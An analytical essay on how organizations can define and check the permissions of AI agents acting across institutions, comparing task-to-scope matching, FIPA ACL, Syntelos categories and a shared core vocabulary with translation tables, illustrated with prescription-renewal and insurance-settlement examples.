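An authorization server could read a description of the task and judge which scopes the task needs, instead of relying on names. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues tested this idea at Cisco in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025). In their design, a trusted intermediary records the user's request before the agent receives it, and forwards it to the authorization server. If the user asks for a list of search services and the agent requests permission to list subscriptions as well, the server should grant only the permission to list search services.

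The researchers built the ASTRA dataset from 12 public MCP servers. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to write realistic tasks that needed one, two or three tools but didn't ask for them directly. They paired tasks with both correct and incorrect tools. In the tests, 80% of the incorrect tools came from the same server as the correct one, and the rest came from other servers.

They compared two methods. In the similarity method, GPT-4o describes an ideal tool for the task, and the software approves the requested tool only if its description is the closest match and similar enough. The direct method asks GPT-4o whether the requested tool suits the task. The researchers used the similarity method only for tasks with a single tool. On ASTRA's test set, they found:

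| Method | Tools needed | Precision | Recall | Incorrect requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | Under 1% |
| Direct | 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | About 7% |
| Direct | 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | About 10% |
| Direct | 3 | 0.81 | 0.57 | About 13% |

The last column is a calculation from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that about half of the requests were incorrect.

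For single tools, the direct method has a higher F-measure (0.96 compared with 0.71), but it approves roughly ten times as many incorrect requests. Average scores in ontology matching have the same problem. The similarity method is safer, but few organizations would tolerate a system that refuses 45% of valid requests.

Both kinds of error became more common as tasks needed more tools. A task that needs three tools can fail if the server refuses any of them. If each correct request has a 0.57 chance of approval and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are approved is 0.57³, or about 0.19, which gives a false-negative rate of about 0.81. El Helou and colleagues report a similar rate, 0.78, for the combined decisions on these tasks.

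The direct method did better with clearer instructions. Its recall for three tools was 0.86 on Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks tend to list each step explicitly. A hospital would probably get better decisions by writing "renew the same drug at the same dose" than by writing "keep this patient's treatment going". The best models of late 2026 would probably also do better than GPT-4o.

Two other limitations would remain even with a better model. The researchers chose the incorrect tools at random, so few were likely to be as similar to the correct ones as substituting is to renewing. They suggest harder tests that imitate an adversary. The server also evaluates a tool by its name and description. If the pharmacy's `renew_prescription` tool allows substitution but its description does not mention it, the server would approve the tool for a same-drug renewal even if it interpreted the description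 perfectly.

### The case for local meaning, and its cost

The receiver has good reasons to define its own permissions. The pharmacy knows which functions in its system send an order and which only save a draft, what it has in stock and which laws apply to it. It is also responsible for what happens in its system. If an outside committee widened the definition of "renew", a pharmacy bound by that definition might have to allow acts it considers unsafe. With its own definition, it can close a loophole the same day. In a regulatory example from Diaconu and colleagues, a European financial agent presents a statement that it complies with EU privacy law, and the American institution that receives the statement must decide whether this also satisfies its own rules.

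These reasons support a right to refuse requests more strongly than a right to define their terms. The pharmacy could accept a shared definition of "renew, same drug and dose" and still turn down any request it disliked. It could also accept fixed rules for evaluating a permission and keep its own veto. It would lose only the freedom to accept a request and then do something else. The patient who takes the tablet and the hospital that sent the agent also bear some of the risk. As Epic's private test for treatment showed, a receiver's own definition can be hard for outsiders to discover or contest.

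Local definitions also require a separate agreement with each partner. Developers are already reducing the technical part of this work. AGNTCY explains that to let an agent call a partner's agent, someone normally has to register the calling agent with the partner's authorization server, exchange a secret, and maintain the registration and the secret, for every agent and every partner. A draft OAuth method, which MCP now recommends where no registration exists, instead lets the server fetch the agent's details from a web address. The partner can then identify the agent without prior arrangement, but it still needs to know what the agent's scopes mean.

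Suppose a hospital has 20 permissions and works with 200 pharmacies that each define their own. The hospital needs 4,000 mappings, which would take one person about four months of full-time work at ten minutes each. If every pharmacy revises its list once a year, the hospital also has to review about four lists a week. These numbers are invented and many mappings would be easy, but each pharmacy faces the same work with every hospital it serves. A large hospital might pay for this, but a small clinic would more likely accept each pharmacy's definitions without reading them.

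## FIPA ACL and Syntelos: vocabularies meant for every domain

If two hundred pharmacies all used the same vocabulary, a small clinic would not have to accept their definitions unread. At least two projects have tried to provide a shared vocabulary for agents in every field. FIPA ACL, an agent language from around 2000, standardized the types of message that agents send each other. Syntelos, a recent proposal by Daniel Hardman, classifies agents' reasons for interacting.

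### Speech acts in FIPA ACL

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities founded in 1996, based its Agent Communication Language (ACL) on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a soccer referee, who changes the state of the game by calling "foul", while a player who shouts the same word does not.

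FIPA (2002) lists 22 acts, including inform, request, propose, agree and refuse. In one example, an agent requests the delivery of a box, and the other agent agrees but gives the job low priority. FIPA defines "request" and "agree" but leaves "deliver" to the vocabulary named in the message's ontology field.

The definitions refer to beliefs and intentions. Before agent *i* informs agent *j* of a statement α, this condition must hold:

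Bᵢ α ∧ ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ α ∨ Uifⱼ α)

In words, *i* believes α and does not think that *j* already has a firm or tentative opinion about it. The intended effect is Bⱼ α, meaning that *j* comes to believe α. An agent that agrees to a request informs the other agent that it intends to act once a stated condition holds. A pharmacy's agent could satisfy this definition and still send the patient rosuvastatin, because it sincerely intends to do what the pharmacy calls renewing.

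The "cancel" act would also be a weak way to withdraw a permission, because it only informs the receiver that the sender no longer intends the requested action to happen. To stop work already under way, the sender has to make a new request, which the receiver is free to ignore.

### Why few organizations adopted it

Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, reported that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not communicate. Singh wanted to define messages by their social effects instead of by mental states. One agent can't observe what another believes, so it can't check whether an "inform" was sincere. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) cites the criticism that the computation needed to verify an agent's compliance is a "major obstacle", and reports that some agent programming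 languages ignore the formal meanings. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for laboratory instruments, calls the formal meanings impractical to implement and verify.

Under the social approach, an act creates or changes a commitment between the parties. For example, a pharmacy might commit to supplying the same drug at the same dose whenever the hospital sends a valid renewal. An auditor could then compare the order with what the pharmacy dispensed. The social approach is a much better basis for permissions, though the two organizations would still have to agree on what counts as the same drug.

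Other explanations put less weight on the formal meanings. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) says complex ontology management and verbose message formats limited FIPA ACL to academic and defense uses. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) say FIPA agents were a poor match for the web because they had to keep track of long conversations, while a web server can usually handle each request separately. They also think the agents of the time could do too little of value to justify adopting complicated standards.

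FIPA (2000) specified an "ontology agent" that other agents could ask for a translation between ontologies. Suguri, Kodama and colleagues, in *Implementation of FIPA Ontology Service*, built one and tried it on an online shop that combined several databases. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, therefore slightly overstate the problem when they add that the ontology field was merely a label, with no mechanism for reconciling two different ontologies. But the service was optional and remained experimental, as the tutorial *FIPA Ontology Service* notes, and an ontology agent could reply that it was unable to translate. FIPA had standardized how to ask for a translation, but someone still had to write it. In one of FIPA's scenarios, which links an American car vocabulary to a French one, a human designer supplies the mapping.

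FIPA also defined levels of translation, but its examples show why those levels do not suit permissions. In one example, an English vocabulary divides citrus fruit into lemons and oranges, while the French term *agrume* also includes grapefruit. FIPA maps "citrus" to *agrume* and calls the two vocabularies "strongly translatable" in that direction, a level reserved for translations that lose no information. Every lemon and orange is an *agrume*, but if a hospital kitchen's agent may order only "citrus", the translated permission also covers grapefruit, which in large amounts can raise the level of atorvastatin in a patient's blood.

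In another example, coriander is listed under parsley in a Chinese cooking vocabulary, because cooks use the leaves, and under pepper in a European one, because cooks use the seeds. FIPA calls these vocabularies "approximately translatable". That label applies to the vocabularies as a whole, so it alone would not show that they classify coriander differently.

Several of these explanations may be right. The most relevant evidence for permissions comes from Agentcities, an experiment in connecting FIPA agents. Petrova and colleagues report that even agents that complied with the standard needed extra agreements outside it to work together. The agents' developers had already accepted the complexity, so simpler message formats would not have removed that need.

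### How Syntelos classifies an interaction

In *Intent and Boundaries*, Hardman imagines a man named Arthur who presses "Watch" on his television to see a drama. The streaming service takes the click as consent to a more expensive subscription. Arthur's proximate intent is to press the button, his ultimate intent is to relax, and watching the drama lies in between. Hardman's term "intent boundary" means the point at which an outsider no longer knows enough about someone's intent to justify going further. Here, the service should have asked before charging him.

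Syntelos categorizes interactions by shared outcomes so that both sides can use the same categories. Each category has a *telos* (Greek for "purpose"), the outcome that every rational participant would accept as the reason for the interaction. The telos should be as specific as possible and as close to the participants' ultimate intents as they can agree on. The buyer of a camera may want to photograph birds and the seller may need rent money, but both would recognize the sale as an exchange of property for money.

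The tree has eight root categories:

| Root | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `/relate` | Human connection | Catching up with a friend |
| `/share` | Exchanging or creating knowledge | Querying a database |
| `/care` | The well-being of a living subject | Performing surgery |
| `/serve` | Skilled work on the physical world | Fixing a leak |
| `/align` | Coordinating time, place or movement | Sending a calendar invitation |
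| `/trade` | Exchanging ownership, rights or value | Buying a book |
| `/operate` | Managing systems or subordinates | Telling an AI to book a flight |
| `/govern` | Establishing order, truth, permission or consensus | Checking a driver's license |

Paths run from general to specific. For instance, `/trade/swap` means an exchange on fixed terms and `/trade/bid` means an auction. Each definition applies to the whole path, so the same word can mean something else in another branch.

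Syntelos keeps its tree small by taking finer detail from outside code lists. Someone selling men's shoes would use `/trade/swap`, give "seller" as the role and add 53111601, the code for men's shoes in the product classification UNSPSC. Blue shoes and red shoes don't need separate categories, because the interaction is the same. Larger tasks become a sequence of categories, so choosing a trip and paying for it are separate interactions. The list of categories is provisional, and a standards organization would have to settle the final version.

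### Testing the case against existing classifications

Syntelos rests partly on an argument that existing classifications leave a gap:

| Classification | What it covers | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| NAICS | North American industries | Identifies a caller as a software company, but not whether it wants to sell, hire or collect a bill |
| UNSPSC | Products and services | Names a docking station, but not what anyone wants to do with it |
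| ISO 20022 | Financial messages | Has no terms for booking a doctor's appointment |
| Schema.org actions | Actions described on web pages | Serves search engines, and puts buying and selling in different categories |
| W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary | Purposes for processing personal data | Does not separate sending a marketing offer from asking for one |

The first two objections are right, since a permission needs a verb. The objection to ISO 20022 concerns only its scope. Within finance, its detailed terms are closer to what a bank needs for a permission than `/trade/lend` is. The objections to Schema.org and the privacy vocabulary are mostly about missing or awkward roles, which a separate role field could fix, as it does in Syntelos. A sample Syntelos request even includes a UNSPSC code and a purpose from the privacy vocabulary. The objections show a real gap, but they better support adding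 a general category to these lists than replacing them.

### Whether one category fits both parties

In Syntelos, the buyer and the seller both use `/trade/swap`, and software matches them by their roles. Hardman (2020) preferred verbs with a direction, such as "sell", in *Goal Codes*, an earlier standard for digital identity software. A general verb for commerce "would often be a mistake", because the other party can't tell whether the sender wants to buy or sell. The role field in Syntelos solves this problem, as long as every policy checks it.

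It works well for buying and selling, but less well for loans. In one Syntelos example, a customer wants to receive calls from a bank about an existing loan and block scammers who offer new ones. Both calls fall under `/trade/lend`. The caller's role, "creditor" or "lender", distinguishes them, although most people would use either word for a bank. One version of the example has one policy that allows callers with the role "lender" and another that blocks them. This is probably a drafting error, but it shows that roles need to be defined as carefully as categories.

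The scammer can also choose the role "creditor". Hardman acknowledges in the earlier standard that senders declare their own goals. Requesters do the same with the "treatment" code.

### Broad refusals and broad grants

A policy for one category also covers everything beneath it unless a more specific policy overrides it, so nobody has to write a rule for every category. For example, a person could reject all retail sales under `/trade/swap` but accept auctions of vintage cameras under `/trade/bid`.

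The suggested order of checks does not quite fit this rule. Software first checks whether the person accepts trade at all and, if not, rejects the request immediately. Someone who blocked all trade except auctions would therefore never receive an auction offer. Checking the most specific rule first would fix this.

Inheritance is safe for refusals, since a ban on `/trade` covers any new kind of trade. It is riskier for grants, because a new subcategory may permit acts the issuer never considered. Syntelos proposes labeling MCP tools with these categories. An agent might then be allowed to use every `/share/ask` tool but need approval for `/trade/swap`. The examples for `/share/ask` are querying a database and asking about the weather. If a hospital labeled its record search `/share/ask`, an agent granted that category to check the forecast could also read patients' files.

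A defender could reply that accepting a category only means agreeing to start an interaction. Someone who accepts an identity check, for example, has not yet agreed to reveal a passport number. That rule is sensible when the only decision is whether to respond. Hardman tolerates some confusion in goal codes for the same reason, since at worst two agents discover their disagreement a step or two later. But if the agents disagree about what a prescription means, the pharmacy may have dispensed the wrong drug by then.

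### Filing a prescription renewal

Syntelos puts prescribing under `/care/treat`, along with performing surgery and checking vital signs. Paying for the tablets would come under `/trade/swap`, and arranging delivery under `/align/move`. With this separation, the hospital could let its agent request a renewal without letting it spend the patient's money.

Suppose the hospital's agent sends a request with the category `/care/treat`, the role "prescriber" and an outside code for 20 mg atorvastatin tablets. The pharmacy would learn this much:

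| What the pharmacy needs to know | Does the request contain it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the request concerns care or a sale | Yes, in the category |
| The drug and its strength | Yes, in the drug code |
| Whether this is a renewal or a first prescription | No |
| How many tablets the patient takes each day | No |
| Whether the pharmacy may substitute rosuvastatin | No |
| Whether a clinician has reviewed the request | No |

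Extra fields could supply the missing facts, but the hospital and the pharmacy would have to agree on what those fields mean, as they would with a structured OAuth request. A standards body could also add `/care/treat/renew`, but it would then have to decide whether renewing includes substitution, which the two organizations already disagreed about.

A category may be easy to agree on only because it is broad. Utah's officials and its medical board could probably both accept `/care/treat` for the Doctronic program and still disagree about whether each renewal requires a reassessment.

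Some tasks also fit more than one branch. In an example, *Goal Codes* puts scheduling a medical procedure under health care, with the code `cci.healthcare.procedure.schedule`. Syntelos would presumably put it under `/align/meet`, with other appointments. A hospital that blocked an agent from everything under `/care` might not realize that the agent could still move a patient's surgery.

### The case for a universal schema

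Many tasks cross sectors. An agent arranging a patient's surgery in another city, for example, may have to deal with a hospital, an insurer, an airline, a hotel and the patient's employer. If each sector has its own permission vocabulary, the rule "don't spend money without asking me" needs a separate version for each. With a universal schema, one rule about `/trade` could cover both the hotel bill and the airfare. People often think about their limits in such general terms, and few patients would want to learn how airlines classify payments.

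Agents that have never met also need a shared language just to negotiate which vocabulary to use. FIPA faced this problem with its translation service and specified a common language for describing ontologies. Fleming and colleagues propose a handshake in which two agents list the versioned vocabularies they support, choose one they share, and check later messages against it. The handshake, at least, has to be universal. If the agents have no vocabulary in common, the receiver could still use a general category to decide whether to pass the request to its billing office or to a pharmacist.

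The savings could be large too. If 200 organizations each have their own vocabulary and every pair needs a crosswalk, the total is

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

With a universal schema in the middle, each organization needs only one, for a total of 200.

### Objections and replies

The 200 crosswalks are useful for permissions only if the universal terms preserve the distinctions that permissions depend on. Mapping both "renew prescription" and "change medication" to `/care/treat` would erase the difference between them. Labeling these mappings as broader and using them only to route requests would be safe, but organizations would still have to compare their narrower terms before allowing an agent to act, so the crosswalks would save much less work.

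Another objection is cost. In the early 2000s, supporters of the Semantic Web hoped to label the whole web with formal meanings that agents could use. According to Petrova and colleagues, the labels cost too much to maintain and nobody had a business model to pay for them. The Semantic Web's founders acknowledged in 2006 that the idea was still largely unrealized. Defenders can cite Schema.org, a general vocabulary that appeared on more than 31% of web pages by 2016, and language models should make labeling much cheaper. But Schema.org's success is weaker evidence for permissions, because a wrong label on a recipe only spoils a search result, while someone would have to check the labels on permissions.

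Language models might instead make a universal schema unnecessary. Petrova and colleagues describe a shift from encoding meaning in data to having models interpret it. Fleming and colleagues tested whether models still benefit from a schema by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 ambiguous questions on general subjects. In one comparison, it answered 33% correctly by guessing, 35% when it could ask the user what they meant, and 51% when it also had a list of possible meanings.

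In a test on flight bookings, the model got 72% right with or without the list. The ambiguity there was usually a missing airline preference, which the model could detect without knowing which airlines were available. In both tests, software always answered the model's question correctly, so results with real users might be worse.

These results support shared schemas for cases where the possible meanings depend on the subject. One example is whether "renew" includes rosuvastatin, and a model without information about substitution might never generate that question. But the useful part of the schema was its list of specific meanings, and Syntelos's broad categories do not provide such a list for a renewal.

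Defenders have a better answer if they no longer insist that one schema express every permission. Singh saw a tension between a common standard and local dialects, but considered both desirable. A patient could use `/trade` to forbid all unapproved spending, while the hospital used a pharmacy term to authorize the same drug at the same dose. The pharmacy would need to check both before filling and charging for the prescription.

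## A shared core with industry profiles and translation tables

A patient's general ban on spending and a hospital's specific permission to renew a drug can work together only if the pharmacy's software can interpret both. In May 2026, Madhira proposed a standard in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* with a small core vocabulary that every participant must recognize, including terms such as the issuer, the amount and the time of a request. Each industry adds its own terms in a versioned profile. Each receiver uses a translation table to link the shared terms to fields in its own system, so it doesn't have to rename anything in its databases.

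Madhira wants to remove the differences in interpretation that OAuth allows. Under the proposed standard, two receivers with the same signed authorization and the same request should reach the same decision if they also use the same vocabularies and translation rules.

### What an authorization contains

An authorization has four parts. Madhira illustrates them with two invented companies, an insurer called MegaInsure and a car repair business called BodyShopCo:

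| Part | In the insurance example |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity | MegaInsure's agent "negotiator-7", which negotiates settlements |
| The issuer's identity | MegaInsure's claims authority |
| Permissions | `claim.settle` |
| Constraints | USD 500 to USD 5,000, two types of car claim, April 18, 2026 only |

The issuer signs all four parts together, so nobody can change one without invalidating the signature. The signed package can be an ordinary web token or another format, and the receiver can evaluate it with any policy software. The receiver may add stricter rules but may not loosen the issuer's. A pharmacy therefore could not grant more than the hospital did, but it would keep its right to refuse a request, which is the best-supported part of the case for local control.

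The core has four types of constraint:

| Type | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | A number against a fixed value | The settlement is at most USD 5,000 |
| Time window | Whether the request falls within a period | Weekdays in April |
| List | Whether a value is on an allowed list, and not on a denied one | Payments to vendors A, B and C only |
| Text pattern | Whether text matches exactly, or has a given start, end or simple wildcard pattern | Any record under `claims/auto/` |

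A request must pass every constraint in its authorization. The receiver must refuse the request if the authorization contains an unknown type of constraint or if the request lacks a field that a constraint mentions. Industries may add types, but they must specify how software evaluates them and what happens when they fail. Madhira keeps the core types simple so that all receivers' software will evaluate them identically. He leaves out regular expressions, a more powerful way of matching text, because programs interpret them differently and some can take extremely long to run.

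Simple constraints can still combine into fairly detailed permissions. In another of Madhira's examples, an agent carries the paperwork for an aircraft part from one supplier to the next. The agent may show only certificates of origin, test certificates and proof that the materials comply with the rules. It may show them only to the main contractor, a certified auditor or a regulator, and at most 100 records at a time.

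The same types could express the atorvastatin renewal much more exactly than a SMART scope can. The hospital could allow one drug code, at most one tablet a day, and only the value "none" in a substitution field. A pharmacy without that field would have to refuse, whereas under the draft by Diaconu and colleagues it could ignore the condition and continue. The hospital would still need a new authorization for each prescription, as with SMART's search conditions, though its software could issue these automatically.

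A numeric limit also applies to only one request at a time, so a ceiling of USD 5,000 does not stop an agent from making two settlements of USD 4,000 on the same claim. Madhira proposes an optional extension for running totals, which could limit an agent's orders to USD 2,000 each and USD 50,000 in a week. The authorization names a trusted counter, and the receiver must refuse the request if it can't reach the counter or the counter's total is too old.

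### The core vocabulary and the industry profiles

The core vocabulary has 27 terms. Every receiver's software must recognize eight of them, which cover the issuer, the agent, the intended receiver, the permission and the relevant times. Another 16, such as the amount, currency, recipient and region, matter only when an authorization uses them. The remaining three support running totals.

Industry profiles add terms such as `insurance.claim_type`. Madhira plans profiles for insurance settlements and supply-chain evidence, and mentions health care only as another sector that could have one.

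The core has a place for a permission but no list of permissions, so an industry profile would have to define what "renew" includes. Precise wording is especially important because Madhira's pseudocode translates only the field names in constraints. It compares the permission itself as plain text, so `rx.renew` would match even if two organizations meant different things by it. A profile could prevent this misunderstanding by defining `rx.renew` as renewing the same drug at the same dose, as long as the pharmacy builds its system to follow that definition.

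Some core definitions are loose too. The term `core.amount` means a "monetary or quantitative value", while `core.quantity` means a measured amount other than money, so a count of tablets fits both. Suppose a hospital sets a limit of 30 on `core.amount`, meaning tablets, and the pharmacy uses that term for the price in dollars. The pharmacy would allow 90 tablets that cost $12 and refuse 30 tablets that cost $45. Specifying units would prevent this mistake, but numeric limits don't require them.

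### How a receiver resolves a term

An alias is an approved link between a shared term and a field in the receiver's own system. Before it tests a constraint, the receiver's software follows these steps:

1. Find the translation table. Refuse if it is missing, untrusted or too old.
2. Look for the constraint's term in the core vocabulary and then in the industry profile. Refuse if neither contains it.
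3. Check the table for conflicting aliases. Refuse if it finds any.
4. Find the local field that the alias points to. Refuse if there is none.
5. Compare the type of the local field with the type the vocabulary requires, such as a decimal number. Refuse if they differ.
6. Read the field's value in the request. Refuse if the field is absent.
7. Test the constraint against that value.

Each refusal includes a reason, such as "semantic_alias_missing", which staff can use to repair the table. The software may not guess or negotiate while deciding, because two receivers could then reach different answers. An agent that needs to ask which Springfield the customer meant must therefore do so before sending the request.

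In Madhira's main example, MegaInsure's agent asks BodyShopCo's system to accept a settlement of USD 3,200 for a collision. BodyShopCo's software first checks the signature on the authorization and whether it trusts the issuer. It then confirms that MegaInsure addressed the authorization to BodyShopCo, that the agent holds the right cryptographic key, and that the authorization has not expired or been withdrawn. The authorization includes `claim.settle`, and the request arrives on the permitted day. The amount is between the minimum of USD 500 and the maximum of USD 5,000, and the claim type is allowed. BodyShopCo's own rules also require a case number, which the request contains, so the software allows the settlement.

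If the agent asks for USD 7,500 instead, the software refuses the request because it exceeds the ceiling, and records the failed constraint and the details of the request. The two companies can then work out whether the agent exceeded its authority or MegaInsure set the ceiling too low for the claim.

This example does not test the translation steps, because the request already uses shared names such as `core.amount`. A receiver whose own system uses different names would be a harder case.

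### A wrong alias that passes every check

Suppose MegaInsure wants a human adjuster to handle any repair that costs more than USD 5,000. It gives its agent a USD 5,000 limit on `core.amount`, the gross cost of the repair. The approved translation table links `core.amount` to a field in BodyShopCo's system called `settlement_total`. Despite its name, this field holds the net amount, which is the cost minus the customer's deductible.

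The agent then agrees to a repair with a gross cost of USD 5,300. The deductible is USD 500, so the field contains 4,800.

| Check | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the table present, trusted and recent? | Yes | Continue |
| Does the vocabulary contain `core.amount`? | Yes, as a decimal number | Continue |
| Does the table have one clear alias for it? | Yes, `settlement_total` | Continue |
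| Do the types match? | Both are decimal numbers | Continue |
| Does the request contain the field? | Yes, with the value 4,800 | Continue |
| Is the value at most 5,000? | Yes | Allow |

The software allows a settlement that is USD 300 over the limit MegaInsure intended. Failing closed protects against unknown, missing or contradictory terms because software can detect them. Here the value is in the wrong field but has the right type, so the software detects no problem.

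Another receiver might link `core.amount` to a gross field and refuse the same settlement, and both would be following the standard. Madhira's guarantee of consistent decisions can be written as

*D* = *f*(*C*, *R*, *V*, *M*)

where *D* is the decision, *C* the signed authorization, *R* the request, *V* the versions of the profiles and vocabularies, and *M* the translation table. For fixed inputs there is only one decision. But the two receivers have different tables, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The standard would remove differences between policy programs, while differences between translation tables could remain.

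Madhira acknowledges that a receiver's software may "execute correctly against the wrong resolved input" and calls this the central tradeoff of the approach. Requiring everyone to use identical field names instead would limit the standard to organizations that had already negotiated their data formats with each other. That is a good reason to accept translation, but translation makes reviewing each alias as important as reviewing the authorization.

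An attacker can cause this error deliberately by getting a table to link a term to the wrong field, which is called alias poisoning. Madhira's defenses are to require approval of tables, check types, detect conflicting aliases, and refuse in cases of doubt. The publication or approval of a table can still fail. The conflict check would not have caught BodyShopCo's error, because the table listed only the net field for `core.amount`. If the table had also listed the gross field, the software would have found a conflict and refused.

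A more precise shared term would help. An insurance profile could define `insurance.gross_settlement`, and MegaInsure could apply its ceiling to that term. Someone could still link it to the wrong field, but a reviewer is more likely to question an alias from "gross settlement" to a net amount than one from "amount" to "total". MegaInsure should also specify the currency in a separate list constraint, because the written rule for numeric limits compares the numbers without checking their currencies.

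BodyShopCo has little financial reason to look for this mistake, because it enforces a limit on a settlement that it presumably hopes will be high. Madhira treats a malicious receiver as a problem that authorization alone can't solve, but an honest receiver may also be slow to investigate an error that brings it more business. MegaInsure could protect itself by checking the gross amount on its own system before its agent makes an offer. BodyShopCo's check would then be a second safeguard in case someone had tampered with the agent.

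Letting the other side enforce the ceiling also puts the agent at a disadvantage in a negotiation. BodyShopCo's software has to read the authorization, so BodyShopCo can learn that the agent may pay up to USD 5,000, and it then has less reason to accept USD 3,200. Madhira warns that authorizations can reveal transaction limits, and suggests that cryptographic proofs might show that an amount is within its limit without revealing unrelated details. The core standard does not include such a method.

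### Testing a translation, and dealing with errors afterward

Madhira's paper contains a specification and pseudocode but reports no implementation. It leaves an open-source implementation, speed measurements, and test cases to future work. The worked example covers one request that passes and one that fails.

The planned tests for translation cover out-of-date tables, conflicting aliases, mismatched types and unsupported profile versions. Software can recognize all of these errors, but BodyShopCo's table has none of them. A useful additional test would send BodyShopCo a sample claim with a gross cost of USD 5,300 and a net cost of USD 4,800, for which the right answer is a refusal. BodyShopCo would fail this test and discover the wrong alias. If none of the sample claims had a deductible, however, gross and net would be equal and BodyShopCo would pass. Someone therefore has to think of both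 likely readings before the test designer can choose cases where they give different answers.

The audit record might not reveal the error either. Madhira requires a signed record of each decision, with the result of every constraint and the relevant details of the request. An auditor who saw that 4,800 was within a limit of 5,000 would have no reason to object unless the record also contained the gross amount.

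Responsibility would also be unclear. Madhira lists who would presumably be at fault in several kinds of failure, such as the issuer for a mistake in the authorization it signed and the receiver for skipping a required check. The list doesn't cover a receiver that followed every step but used an approved table that was wrong. In that case, MegaInsure could blame BodyShopCo for supplying the alias, and BodyShopCo could blame whoever approved it.

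### Who maintains the shared terms

In Madhira's proposal, the steward of a profile could be an industry association, a regulator, a standards body or a pair of trading partners. Each receiver chooses which stewards to trust, so there is no single world authority. Stewards publish profiles and translation tables as signed versions that nobody may alter afterward. A change that affects decisions requires a new major version and a period for switching over. Receivers may accept both an old authority and its replacement only during a declared transition period, after which they must refuse anything that depends on the old one.

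Minor updates may add aliases or clarify descriptions, as long as they do not change how software evaluates a constraint. This rule needs care because a new alias can change a decision without changing any definition. If BodyShopCo's table had no alias for `core.amount`, its software would refuse every settlement with a ceiling. If a minor update then linked the term to the net field, the software would start allowing them, including the one for USD 5,300. A new alias should get the same review as a new permission, since a mapping is a kind of grant.

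Two profiles may define the same concept differently. Suppose a hospital association defines "renew" as the same drug at the same dose, while a pharmacy association's definition also includes substitution. Under Madhira's rules, software must distinguish the two terms by profile, name and version, and may not merge them. A pharmacy can accept either definition, accept both under separate names, or refuse requests that depend on a definition it doesn't support. Keeping the terms separate is much safer than treating them as equivalent. But if the pharmacy accepts only its own association's profile, the hospital can't authorize a renewal that excludes substitution unless that profile also has a narrower term.

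Organizations can discover some of these mismatches early. Madhira wants each receiver to publish a signed file that lists the vocabularies, profile versions and trusted authorities it accepts, along with the fields it requires. An agent can read the file before it sends an authorization and look for another pharmacy if the profiles don't match. The file doesn't have to include the receiver's aliases, so MegaInsure could learn that BodyShopCo supports the core vocabulary without learning which field it uses for `core.amount`. Publishing the aliases, with a short definition of each local field, would let MegaInsure's staff catch the error before any claim arrived.

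### Delegation across organizations

Madhira lets an agent pass part of its authority to another, but only if each constraint stays the same or becomes stricter. The agent can lower a spending ceiling or shorten a list of vendors, for example, but can't drop either constraint. This arrangement is mainly for agents in a single trust domain.

Madhira advises against making delegation the default across organizations, for four reasons. A chain of signatures shows where authority came from but not who controlled the agent that finally acted. The organizations may be subject to different regulations, and a security breach at one could expose authority granted by another. Their permissions also may not mean the same thing.

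Instead, each organization's agent should act under its own organization's authority and ask the other for a service. In the prescription example, the hospital's agent would ask the pharmacy for a renewal, and the pharmacy's agent would carry it out under the pharmacy's authority. If the pharmacy then needed its mail-order partner, it would send that partner a separate request.

This makes responsibility clearer, but it has a drawback that Madhira does not discuss. Under delegation, the rule against dropping constraints would carry the hospital's "no substitution" condition all the way to the mail-order partner. But with separate requests, the partner sees only what the pharmacy has authorized, so the condition reaches the partner only if the pharmacy copies it into the new request. The hospital would need either a contract that requires the pharmacy to copy it or confirmation from the partner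 of what it dispensed.

Others are still working on delegation between organizations. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, July 2026) compares two kinds of delegation evidence with the nine requirements in Reece's draft. One records each step of the delegation, and the other traces the authority back to a named person. Both help establish who granted authority to whom, but not what the terms in the grant mean.

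### The arithmetic of a hub

The core vocabulary and the profiles act as a hub, a shared set of terms through which organizations translate instead of translating directly into each other's terms. Suppose *n* organizations each have their own vocabulary, and any of them may send a request to any other. A mapping that is safe in one direction may grant too much in the other, so each pair needs two one-way mappings, for a total of

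*n*(*n* − 1)

With a hub, each organization needs one mapping into the shared terms and another out of them, for a total of 2*n*.

| Organizations | Direct mappings | Mappings through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 400 |

The earlier figure of 19,900 crosswalks for 200 organizations counted both directions as one.

These totals exaggerate the savings, since few organizations deal with all the others. If each organization has *d* partners, they need *n* × *d* one-way mappings, so a hub needs fewer only when *d* is greater than 2. A national pharmacy chain that serves thousands of hospitals and clinics would save a lot of work. A clinic that sends every prescription to the same pharmacy might find it easier to compare the two lists directly.

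A shared core requires two translations for every request instead of one, so errors can compound. In Madhira's design, the issuer translates its rules into shared terms when it writes the authorization. Someone at MegaInsure has to turn "repairs over USD 5,000 go to an adjuster" into a limit on `core.amount`, and no software checks whether this person chose the right term. The second translation happens at BodyShopCo, through the alias.

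A hub also changes how far an error spreads. If the hospital wrongly maps its "renew" to one pharmacy's term, the mistake affects only its dealings with that pharmacy. If it wrongly maps "renew" to the shared term, the mistake affects every pharmacy that accepts its requests. But the hospital has to find and correct the error only once, and has many partners who might notice it. Connecting 200 organizations takes 39,800 direct mappings or 400 hub mappings, so the same total effort would allow almost 100 times as much work on each hub mapping. A hub is therefore safer only if its users use some of the time saved to check their mappings.

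### A volunteer vocabulary with a "no mapping" rule

A small open-source project, the Agent Governance Vocabulary, already uses this structure. Its maintainer, Pidlisnyi, hosts the original repository on GitHub under the username aeoess. The project's founding document, *Proposal*, notes that six systems for governing agents use different names for much the same things. It suggests about 50 common names and a published crosswalk from each system's own terms to the common ones, so that no system has to change the names in its code.

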